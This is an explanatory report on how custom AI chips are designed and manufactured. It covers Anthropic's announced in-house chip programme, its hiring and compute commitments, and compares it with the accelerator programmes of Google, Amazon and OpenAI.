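# Anthropic's Custom Chip Team Compared with the In-House AI Chips of Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

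## What a custom AI chip is and how one is made

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the GPU, a general-purpose accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell to any buyer. A custom AI chip is an accelerator that one company designs, alone or with partners, to suit the models it runs. Engineers also call it custom silicon or an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). Google has used its own custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its data centres since 2015. Amazon has Trainium, Meta has MTIA, and OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026.

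Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it plans to develop its own chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Other companies' older programmes can help show what in-house design has given AI developers so far and how long it takes. Companies count development time from different starting points and to different end points, so their figures often measure different things.

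### Arithmetic and memory

Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. The chip stores the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in memory. It moves them to a grid of multipliers, multiplies them by the numbers representing the input, adds the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. The chip's speed therefore depends on how fast it can multiply and how fast the memory can supply the multipliers with data. On large accelerators, that memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of memory dies mounted next to the processor.

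An AI chip can calculate much faster than its memory can supply data. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists Nvidia's H100 GPU at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its memory at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 60 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), the chip must read all 60 gigabytes, which takes about 18 milliseconds, and perform two operations per weight, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip's multipliers are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

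Serving many users together narrows the gap, since the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's token. For a batch of $B$ tokens and a weight matrix of $D$ by $F$ 16-bit numbers, the number of operations per byte moved is

$$\frac{2BDF}{2BD + 2DF + 2BF} \approx B$$

as long as $B$ is small beside $D$ and $F$, which it usually is. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, and Google's TPU v5e about 240. Below roughly that many tokens at once, memory sets the pace. Batching does much less for the key-value cache, the stored record of a conversation that the model rereads at every step. The cache grows with the conversation, and separate conversations mostly cannot share it.

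Training and inference (running the finished model) therefore benefit from different hardware. In training, and in the first phase of inference, when the model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens of a sequence together, and arithmetic speed usually limits performance. In the later phase, called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and memory limits performance. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

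Large models also need many chips, and the links between chips are even slower than memory. In the textbook's example of two TPUs, the link carries 45 gigabytes a second, while each chip's own memory delivers 820. Training sends large blocks of data over such links and needs bandwidth, whereas decode sends many small messages and depends on how soon each one arrives.

### What a custom design can leave out

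Nvidia has to sell the same GPU to customers who run very different programs, while a company that knows its own workload can devote the whole chip to it. Google's first TPU is the clearest example. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes an inference-only chip with 65,536 small multipliers. It had no caches, out-of-order execution or prefetching, which help CPUs and GPUs run unpredictable code, and control logic took up only 2% of the die. The multipliers worked on 8-bit integers, and multiplying those can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers.

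Designers of custom AI chips don't all drop the same features. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI put caches and out-of-order execution back into its cores to cut the small fixed delays that hurt performance when batches are small. OpenAI simplified the memory system and on-chip network instead. Jalapeño is also not meant for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

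Memory is much harder to economise on. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications that Google measured on the first TPU, despite the chip's large capacity for arithmetic. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq tried to do without external memory by filling their chips with fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, call that approach plausible for its time, but language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies later had to add external memory. A custom chip for large language models still needs HBM, whose price per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025.

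### The stages

**Architecture.** A small group decides how large the matrix unit is, how much memory goes with it, which number formats it handles and how the chips connect. The group has to predict what future models will need, because the chip will run models that nobody has trained yet.

In **logic design**, engineers write code, called RTL (register-transfer level), that specifies what each block of the chip does on each clock cycle. Companies license some blocks, such as memory interfaces and high-speed links, instead of designing them. This saves time, but AnySilicon's trade guide *ASIC Tapeout Timelines* lists careless integration of licensed blocks among the most common causes of delay in a first project.

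During **verification**, other engineers look for faults in the design while it is still only code. They simulate it, load it into reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) that mimic the design in hardware, and apply formal methods, which check a property under every possible combination of conditions. This work starts alongside logic design and tends to determine the project's schedule. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers and managers, found that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were running late. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, argues that 60–70% of engineering effort should go to verification and that companies new to chips, including large cloud operators, budget too little for it. Siemens sells verification software,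 so it may overstate the need.

**Physical design.** The team turns the logic into a physical layout by placing the circuits and routing the wires between them, then checks timing, power and compliance with the foundry's manufacturing rules. Designs rarely pass these checks the first time. Fixing a failure can require moving circuits or, occasionally, changing the architecture, and the team may then have to repeat verification.

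Because these four stages overlap and loop back, owners tend to publish one total for all of them. Google's first TPU, a far simpler chip than today's, took 15 months, including building and deploying it. *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025), from the tool vendor Synopsys, reports that AI chip roadmaps have moved from a new release every 18–24 months to one every 12. A release cycle is only the gap between a chip and its successor, so a company with two teams can release a chip every year while each design takes two years. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes design teams under pressure to cut validation from years to months, which suggests that validation normally took years until recently.

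**Tape-out** is the step where the owner or its partner sends the finished design files to the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. Any later correction requires new manufacturing. At the 3-nanometre generation, a set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit, costs tens of millions of dollars. *Anthropic may develop its own AI chips* (Gülen, 2026) cites industry estimates that the full design cost may reach half a billion dollars.

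**Fabrication and packaging.** The foundry makes the dies, and a packaging line mounts them beside the HBM. Finished chips typically come back about six months after tape-out, unless the owner pays extra for speed, according to the Reuters reporting in TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025). Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's tape-out in November 2025 and counted three months of work on real chips by late August 2026, which leaves about the same six months for manufacture.

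**Bring-up.** Engineers power on the first chips and get software to run on them. Teams can write much of that software beforehand on emulators and FPGA prototypes, as Synopsys describes in its own design flow. After three months of bring-up, OpenAI had several large open models running in the lab. Some faults first appear at this stage. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a product can fail once everything runs together under real load, even if each block is correct and the software starts normally in emulation.

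Most designs go back to the foundry for revision at least once. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on ASIC and similar projects reported success with the first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. There were 320 such respondents, so 5% is only about sixteen people and the exact figure is uncertain, but the finding that the great majority needed more than one version is more reliable. A full revision repeats the months of manufacturing, though engineers can keep testing the old version in the meantime. A revision can also be made to improve performance. OpenAI had a second version of its Jalapeño chip (B0) at the foundry while it was showing results from the first (A0), and expected about 25% more performance per watt from B0.

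**Qualification.** The team tests chips across voltages and temperatures, increases the share of manufactured chips that work, and tunes the production tests. AnySilicon warns that this takes a long time, especially for beginners, but doesn't say how long. As a rough guide, OpenAI (2026) had samples of its Jalapeño chip running in the lab in June and aimed for a first deployment by the end of the year, which left about six months for the rest of bring-up and all of qualification.

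During the **ramp**, production rises from the first batches to volume. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of that output at the end of the year. If they are right, most of the chips will arrive about two years after tape-out.

### Who does the work

No AI developer makes a chip alone. The chip owner sets the architecture and usually writes the software. A design partner turns that architecture into a design a factory can make. Broadcom, the best-known design partner, fine-tunes Google's designs for manufacturing and supplies the parts that move data on and off the chip quickly, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The foundry, which manufactures the chip, is usually TSMC. It designs no chips of its own and makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Taiwan News. Memory companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix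 supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A system builder, such as Celestica for OpenAI, then assembles the boards and racks.

The owner of an "in-house" chip can do very different shares of this work. At a minimum, it specifies what it wants and a partner does most of the engineering. OpenAI did more than that, handling the core design while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). An owner may go further and also do the physical design and deal with the foundry itself.

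Anthropic could still end up at several points on this scale. A job listing from Anthropic (2026) seeks specialists in physical design, packaging and foundry technology, which suggests that the company plans to do much of the work itself. But the role also involves handing design releases to an ASIC partner on a fixed schedule and helping decide "where we take design authority versus rely on partners". The choice affects cost as well as control. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's, and they describe Broadcom's as lower but still high. An owner that does more of the design itself could save some of that margin too, but it would need a larger team and face more possible causes of delay.

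### Four clocks

Four intervals cover the life of a chip programme, and two of them end on the same day. The last column of the table uses a fictional company as an example.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire to tape-out | First hire for the chip team | First tape-out | January 2027 to April 2028: 15 months |
| Design to tape-out | Start of design work | First tape-out | July 2027 to April 2028: 9 months |
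| Tape-out to production | First tape-out | First use on the owner's real workload | April 2028 to October 2029: 18 months |
| Production to large share | First production use | The chip carries a large share of the owner's workload | October 2029 to January 2031: 15 months |

The company spends its first six months recruiting and studying options, then designs the chip in nine. The first chips come back in October 2028, and engineers find a fault during bring-up. A corrected version goes to the foundry in January 2029 and returns in July. After three months of qualification, the chip serves its first customers. By January 2031, four years after the company paid the project's first salary, the chip handles half of the company's inference. The company can truthfully advertise a nine-month chip, but that figure covers only the design stage.

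Reported dates don't always mark the same stage. The start of design might mean the first architecture study or the first line of logic code, and a company that wants to report a short development time has an incentive to pick the later one. Tape-out is ambiguous too, since the November 2025 date for Jalapeño refers to the complete package of processor and memory, not just the processor die. OpenAI's figure of nine months for that chip covers design to tape-out, whereas the 15 months for Google's first TPU also include manufacture and deployment.

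## What Anthropic has announced, filed and been reported to be doing

Anthropic started hiring chip engineers in mid-2026 and has not announced a tape-out, so only the first of the four clocks is running. Public knowledge of the programme comes from a few company statements, two job listings, Anthropic's IPO filings, and press reports citing anonymous sources. The press reports came first, and the company later confirmed their main point.

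### From exploration to a team of fifteen

Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (10 April 2026) cites three anonymous sources who said Anthropic was considering the idea. The work was at an early stage, and Anthropic might still decide only to buy chips. One source said the company had no specific design and no dedicated team. A spokesperson declined to comment. Reuters connected the idea with a shortage of AI chips and growing demand for Claude, with annualised revenue above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In the same week, Anthropic also committed to using TPUs in a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom, the companies that develop them.

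In June Anthropic hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, the hire signalled a move from exploration to active development. However, the article appeared in August, after Anthropic had confirmed its own programme.

By July Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had held talks with Samsung Electronics about manufacturing it, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The sources were again anonymous, three people with direct knowledge of the project, and The Information still wrote about what would happen "if" Anthropic went ahead. SiliconANGLE dates the report to early June, which can't be right, because The Information says OpenAI's June unveiling of Jalapeño happened the previous month.

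Samsung has a much smaller share of contract chipmaking than TSMC, but SiliconANGLE points to a new Samsung memory technology, zHBM, that could make AI chips significantly more efficient. Samsung also invested in Anthropic's Series H funding round, together with the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron. The website Tech Jacks Solutions describes the aim as securing supplies of memory and logic chips. On 25 July, a headline on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn said Anthropic had approached SK Hynix for supplies as it turned to designing its own chip. Samsung is therefore a plausible manufacturer, but the talks may not lead to a contract. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) calls Samsung the reported manufacturing partner in its headline, which is more than The Information's sources had said.

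Anthropic made its first statement on 5 August, when a spokesperson told Business Insider that it was building an in-house silicon team. The spokesperson said the company would design hardware and models together so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need", and that hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central. Fstoppers' *Anthropic Builds a Chip Team as AI Demand Surges* quotes the spokesperson calling the team "the latest step in our multi-chip approach". Anthropic therefore presents its own chip as an addition to the chips it buys. It would have reason to do so whatever its long-term plans, since it will depend on those four suppliers for years.

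In a second statement, on 21 August, Anthropic said it had hired Amir Salek, a founder of Google's custom chip programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Salek ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations of the chip. He joined Anthropic's compute team and reports to James Bradbury. Few people have taken AI accelerators into production so many times, and his appointment is better evidence of a serious programme than the 5 August statement, which committed the company to very little.

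In early November the team reportedly had 15 people. Anthropic had no dedicated team about seven months earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) gives the number without naming a source, and it is unclear whether all 15 are chip designers or some are software and systems staff. The article adds that the team uses Claude in its engineering work. Anthropic was also presenting Claude's chip design abilities to prospective shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

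### What the job listings imply

Anthropic's job listings contain more detail about the plan than its statements do. In a listing for chip engineers, last published on 9 August, Anthropic names eight domains in which it is recruiting:

- front-end design, which includes writing the chip's logic;
- pre-silicon verification;
- physical design;
- design for test, which adds circuits that help factory equipment find defective chips;
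- analog and mixed-signal design, needed for parts such as high-speed links;
- technology and foundry, which covers the manufacturing process and the company that runs it;
- CAD and design infrastructure, the software the other engineers work with;
- packaging, together with signal and power integrity.

These domains cover nearly every stage between an architecture and a finished chip, but Anthropic doesn't plan to staff them heavily. Each recruit will be "one of a small number of people covering a large surface" and should be able to make important decisions without a large organisation behind them. Fifteen people across eight domains would be about two per domain. Verification alone took around half of project time in the Siemens survey, and two people could hardly verify a large accelerator without outside help or a lot of automation.

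The salaries also suggest that most of the work will happen elsewhere. Anthropic offers chip engineers between $320,000 and $485,000 a year. Fifteen salaries at the top of that range would total about $7.3 million a year, before shares and benefits. If the design costs anywhere near the estimated $500 million, most of the money would have to go to additional staff, design partners, licences, tools and manufacturing preparation.

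Anthropic's job listing *Technical Program Manager, Silicon* says the manager will be responsible for the chip from architecture definition through tape-out and bring-up to the production ramp. Anthropic calls this "a partner-heavy program by design", and the manager will direct outside design services, vendors of licensed blocks, the foundry, and a contractor that packages and tests the finished chips. But Anthropic also writes that "we've decided to take design authority over it ourselves".

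These two statements are compatible if design authority means the final say over the chip's design, and partners supply much of the labour. The sample projects in the engineers' listing fit that reading. One is to specify the arithmetic unit and defend its choice of number formats. Another is to run quick trial layouts of a critical block, so that the architects learn early how much area and power their ideas would need. Trial layouts of one block are much less work than the physical design of a whole chip, and the partner that receives the design releases could do the rest.

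Anthropic will therefore most likely define the architecture, write the specifications and at least part of the logic, and leave most of the final physical design to a partner, an arrangement similar to OpenAI's with Broadcom. Anthropic also plans to manage the foundry and the packaging contractor itself, which would give it more control over manufacturing than a company that only hands over a specification. It would still have much less control than The Next Web suggested when it called the chip an option that Anthropic "controls entirely", because the company will depend on the foundry, the memory makers and the owners of licensed blocks.

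The listings describe what Anthropic hopes to do, and the plan could change as the team grows. In both listings, Anthropic prefers candidates who know both partner-run and fully in-house programmes and have a view on the trade-offs, so it may not have made a final decision about which work to do itself and which to leave to partners.

Anthropic had apparently not settled the main technical choices when it wrote the job listings, so detailed design of a complete chip can't have been far along. The programme manager will find "no process to inherit" and will help choose the manufacturing technology and the licensed blocks from candidate vendors. The engineers will write specifications while the architecture is still taking shape.

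### Training, inference or both

Anthropic has not said what the chip is for, and its statement mentions neither training nor inference. Martindale's 7 August headline states as fact that it is an inference chip. SiliconANGLE calls that only "likely", citing the example of Jalapeño and saying that inference is often an AI provider's largest infrastructure expense.

Its wording does lean towards inference. Running Claude faster "at the scale our customers need" is a goal for serving a finished model. The listings also name the inference team among the groups that will work with the chip designers, along with teams for kernels (the low-level programs that run on a chip), compilers and infrastructure. Neither names a training team. But Anthropic introduces the engineering role by describing both its training and inference workloads, and both need kernel and compiler engineers.

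SiliconANGLE's argument from cost is weaker for Anthropic than for AI providers in general. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion, went on serving customers. A chip used only for customers' requests would not have affected most of that bill. An inference chip could also do some of the research work, however, because researchers run finished models to test them or to generate training material, for example. Inference is still the better guess for a first chip, since it is the easier workload to isolate and OpenAI made the same choice.

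Several other basic facts are undisclosed:

- **Specification.** Anthropic has published no figures for arithmetic speed, memory or power, and has not named the manufacturing process.
- **Foundry and design partner.** The talks with Samsung are the only reported contact with a foundry, and the company has not confirmed them. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, expects the programme to affect how orders are shared among design partners, but Anthropic has not announced which partner it will use.
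- **Dates.** There is no public date for tape-out or first deployment. Channel Insider's *Why Anthropic’s Chips Matter for the Channel* notes that the company has not said when a chip might arrive.
- **Budget and volume.** Anthropic has given no design budget of its own. Nor has it said how many chips it wants, on which the total cost depends far more.

### The reasons for building one

Anthropic's stated reasons are technical and commercial. Its job listing for the programme manager calls hardware "one of the most direct levers we have on capability, cost, and reliability". Press reports put more weight on supply and independence. The Information's sources spoke of gaining more control over costly computing systems, and Bloomberg suggests that custom chips could help Anthropic cope with shortages and better fit its needs.

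Relief from shortages is the least certain of these reasons. A custom chip needs foundry capacity and high-bandwidth memory, which other chip companies also want. A company with its own design can at least negotiate for both directly. Samsung could offer capacity outside TSMC, which may be part of its appeal, though this isn't in any of the reports.

The case for independence is clearer in Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which was published on 26 October and describes the company's business and risks to future shareholders. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors. They could prioritise their own computing needs, and they may learn enough about Anthropic's requirements to inform their own strategies.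 All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers of it.

Forlini's account of the prospectus lists four kinds of hardware, all from other companies: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic plans a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The company expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute investment. Leasing data centres gets Anthropic out of its competitors' clouds, but the data centres still need accelerators, and two of the four kinds Anthropic uses come from those competitors. A custom chip would address that remaining dependence.

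### What Anthropic spends on compute

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, so spending rose by roughly two thirds from one quarter to the next. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, a little over twice the compute cost.

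Anthropic can easily afford to design a chip. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand, and half a billion dollars pays for about eight days of the company's compute at the second quarter's rate. The harder constraints are likely to be experienced people, time and manufacturing capacity.

A shortage of compute was expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This is a strong argument for Anthropic to have more capacity of its own, but a chip still at an early stage in August 2026 can't supply it soon. At the pace OpenAI planned for Jalapeño, about 22 months from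 the start of design to first deployment, a design begun in August 2026 would reach data centres around the middle of 2028.

### Why the totals for future compute differ

Press reports give different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend, partly because of the date of the filing and partly because of what each total includes. Forlini gives $542–567 billion, while Downing and Mowshowitz give about $800 billion. A week later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gave $895.4 billion, and in mid-November its *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave $900.9 billion.

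| Filing | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original S-1, 26 October (Forlini) | $542–567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026–2027, and $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
| Original S-1, 26 October (Mowshowitz, Downing) | About $800 billion | Probably the same items, plus deals with SpaceX and leases for Anthropic Direct |
| Amendment of 2 November (EconoTimes) | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, but not a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments |
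| Amendment of 10 November (EconoTimes) | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, updated, running to 2045 |

The two October totals differ by about $250 billion although they come from the same document. Forlini reports two items separately from the total: up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity from SpaceX through 2029, and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct. Adding both to $542–567 billion gives $788–813 billion, which matches the other total of about $800 billion.

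The October and November totals are harder to compare. The $895.4 billion excludes $150–175 billion of estimated payments, which appear to be an updated version of the $125–150 billion for later capacity that the October totals include. If so, the comparable October figure is only about $663 billion, and the commitments grew by more than the difference between the headline totals. New contracts could account for much of the increase, and accounting may explain some of it, since the October figure for Direct leases excludes interest.

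About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic has a right to terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note based on reports by CNBC and Reuters. The remaining amount, roughly $682 billion, has no such termination rights or unmet conditions.

In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put the payments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 at $70.7 billion, about three times the annual rate of its compute expense in the second quarter. The comparison is rough because payments and expenses don't fall in the same periods. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56–63 billion before fees, which alone would not cover those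 payments. Trading was due to begin on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week in key test for AI boom*.

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half of the $900.9 billion, before the end of 2030. It has therefore contracted for a large amount of computing capacity for the years in which its first chip could plausibly arrive, which supports its description of the chip as an addition to its other hardware. Even a successful chip would at first compete with capacity that Anthropic has already agreed to pay for. It could replace other chips mainly where the contracts allow termination or in the 2030s.

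## Programme histories: Google and Amazon

Two of the four kinds of hardware that Anthropic uses come from the oldest in-house programmes, Google's and Amazon's. Google started in 2013 because it expected its own neural-network work to outgrow its data centres. Amazon started in 2015 by buying a company of experienced chip designers. Both went through several generations of chips before their hardware did much of the work on large language models.

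### Google's first chip

Google's engineers first discussed special hardware for their data centres in 2006. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the engineers considered GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom designs, and concluded that the few programs able to use such hardware could run almost for free on spare capacity. They changed their minds in 2013, when a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognise speech. Meeting that demand with ordinary CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google began an urgent project to design an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. It bought GPUs for training.

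This chip's 15 months from design to deployment cover two of the four clocks, design to tape-out and tape-out to deployment. Nobody outside Google can separate the two without a tape-out date. If the project started in 2013 and the chip was in use from 2015, the work must have begun in the last quarter of 2013 and finished in the first quarter of 2015.

The engineers, among them Amir Salek, who now works for Anthropic, saved time by keeping the chip simple. They put it on a card that plugs into an existing server, as a GPU does, because integrating it tightly with a CPU might have delayed deployment. The server sends the chip its instructions, so the team didn't have to design and debug circuits to fetch them. They left out support for sparsity, which lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, and chose the size of the main on-chip memory partly to make the compiler easier to write. They also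 used an older 28-nanometre manufacturing process, although the Intel CPU in the same server was made on a 22-nanometre one.

A company starting today could copy only some of these shortcuts. The programs that Google measured on its first TPU had 5 million to 100 million weights, and each card had 8 gigabytes of memory for them. Amazon's language model Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. A chip for models of that size needs HBM, fast links to many other chips and a much more advanced manufacturing process. OpenAI's planned 22 months from the start of design to first deployment is therefore a better guide for Anthropic than Google's 15.

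### Eight generations in eleven years

Google's second TPU, introduced in 2017, was the first that could train models as well as run them. A TPU history on Google's programming tutorial site gives release years for most later generations. It is a weak source because it appears to be sample output from an exercise, but its years match Google's public announcements.

| Generation | Year | Main change |
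|---|---|---|
| First | 2015 | Inference only |
| Second | 2017 | Training as well as inference |
| Third | 2018 | Liquid cooling |
| Fourth | 2021 | Up to 4,096 chips linked in one system |
| Fifth (v5e and v5p) | 2023 | One version for low cost, one for speed |
| Sixth (Trillium) | 2024 | Matrix unit with four times as many multipliers |
| Seventh (Ironwood) | Late 2025 | One chip for both training and inference |
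| Eighth (8t and 8i) | Announced April 2026 | Separate chips for training and inference |

The average interval is about 19 months, but the first four intervals averaged 24 months and the last three took about a year each. Google has also started to release more than one chip per generation. In November 2026 it added two more eighth-generation systems, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year.

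These years don't all mark the same event. Google had been using the first TPU for about a year when it announced the chip in May 2016. It has announced recent generations before releasing them, because it now rents TPUs to customers and wants those customers to plan ahead. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025 and made it generally available about seven months later. It promised to make the eighth generation generally available by the end of 2026.

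Google maintains its yearly releases by developing chip generations in parallel. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, explains that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google foresaw the rising demand for inference "several years ago". His first-hand but vague account implies that Google was working on the eighth generation while still releasing the sixth and perhaps the fifth.

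Estimated dates for the ninth generation show the same overlap. EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relays a schedule that Taiwan's Commercial Times attributed to institutional investors. The investors expect a first tape-out in January 2027, a tape-out of the production design in the second quarter, and shipments in the first quarter of 2028. These third-hand estimates are weak evidence, but the shipment date has some support. Liu's *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (2026) reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, told investors its major customer's second project was on track for mass production in that quarter. The customer is presumably Google.

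On this schedule, Google would need 12 to 14 months from first tape-out to shipment. OpenAI planned about 13 months from tape-out to deployment for Jalapeño, its first chip. If both figures hold, Google's eight generations of experience have not made this stage noticeably faster, probably because most of the time goes to manufacturing at the foundry and testing the finished chips. Google's schedule also includes a second tape-out, so the company apparently expects to revise its first version, as most companies in the Siemens survey had to.

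### Broadcom and the other design partners

Google has never designed a TPU entirely on its own, but it chooses the architecture and fits it to its own models. For the eighth generation, it worked with Google DeepMind, the division that develops its Gemini models. Vahdat reports that they sized the inference chip's on-chip memory to hold the key-value cache of reasoning models in production use, and based the network's bandwidth on what training models with trillions of parameters requires. Making such choices well requires knowledge of the company's future models, which a design partner lacks.

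Broadcom, which prepares Google's TPU designs for manufacture, was the only design partner from 2015 until the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. MediaTek then joined the programme and is thought to have designed the inference chip, 8i, while Broadcom designed the training chip, 8t. A Bank of America analyst estimated that using two suppliers instead of Broadcom alone could cut the cost per chip by up to 30%.

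Tom's Hardware dates MediaTek's arrival to December 2025, but that is more likely when the partnership became public than when the work began. MediaTek's first AI accelerator for data centres began shipping in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). If that accelerator is 8i, as seems likely, a December start would have left nine months to design and manufacture it, and manufacture alone usually takes about six.

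Using several partners can also cause delays. In the ninth generation, changes to one part of the chip, code-named Humufish, forced MediaTek to adjust its own parts. The Commercial Times put the delay at about three weeks, which is small for a project of this length. A larger change late in the design would cause a longer delay, because each partner would have to repeat some of its verification.

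Broadcom remains in the programme for the long term. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 6 April, discloses two agreements with Google. One is to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. The other is to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". The wording leaves unclear whether that date also applies to the first agreement. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) applies it to both. Tom's Hardware describes Broadcom's role as secure until "at least" 2031, although the filing gives 2031 as the latest date.

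Google added Marvell as a third partner on 29 July 2026, when it signed an agreement for custom chips that attach to the TPU system, including inference accelerators, network and storage controllers, and chips that compute close to the memory. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), Google received the right to buy almost 59 million Marvell shares at a fixed price, and nearly all of that right depends on how much it purchases from Marvell. To earn all of it, Google would have to buy $120 billion of these products by the end of Marvell's 2033 fiscal year. Google has no obligation to buy that much, but the size of the target suggests that both companies consider this a major project.

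With more than ten years of experience, Google has been able to spread the work over more partners, but it still hasn't taken all of it in-house. Anthropic's plan for a "partner-heavy" programme is normal by this standard. Google also had enough volume to make a second partner worthwhile, which Anthropic won't have with its first chip.

### Amazon's purchase of Annapurna Labs

Amazon instead bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, in January 2015 for a reported $350 million. That is less than the $500 million it may now cost to design a single leading-edge AI chip. The purchase gave Amazon a team that had already designed chips together, whereas Anthropic is recruiting specialists one at a time.

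Annapurna's engineers began with two non-AI projects: Nitro, which takes over networking and security tasks from a server's main processor, and Graviton, a general-purpose CPU. Amazon needed both on a large scale for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It announced Graviton and its first AI chip, Inferentia, in the same week of November 2018.

| Chip | Announced | Generally available | Gap |
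|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | November 2018 | December 2019 | 12 months |
| Trainium | December 2020 | October 2022 | 22 months |
| Inferentia2 | November 2022 | April 2023 | 5 months |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 | 12 months |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | December 2025 | 12 months |
| Trainium4 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 19–24 months |

Amazon usually announces its chips at re:Invent, its conference at the start of each winter, so announcement dates depend more on the conference calendar than on the state of the chip. A 12-month gap between announcement and release often just means that Amazon announced a chip at one conference and released it at the next. Availability dates are therefore better for comparing generations. Trainium2 became available 26 months after the first Trainium, and Trainium3 12 months after Trainium2. The average of 19 months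 is the same as Google's.

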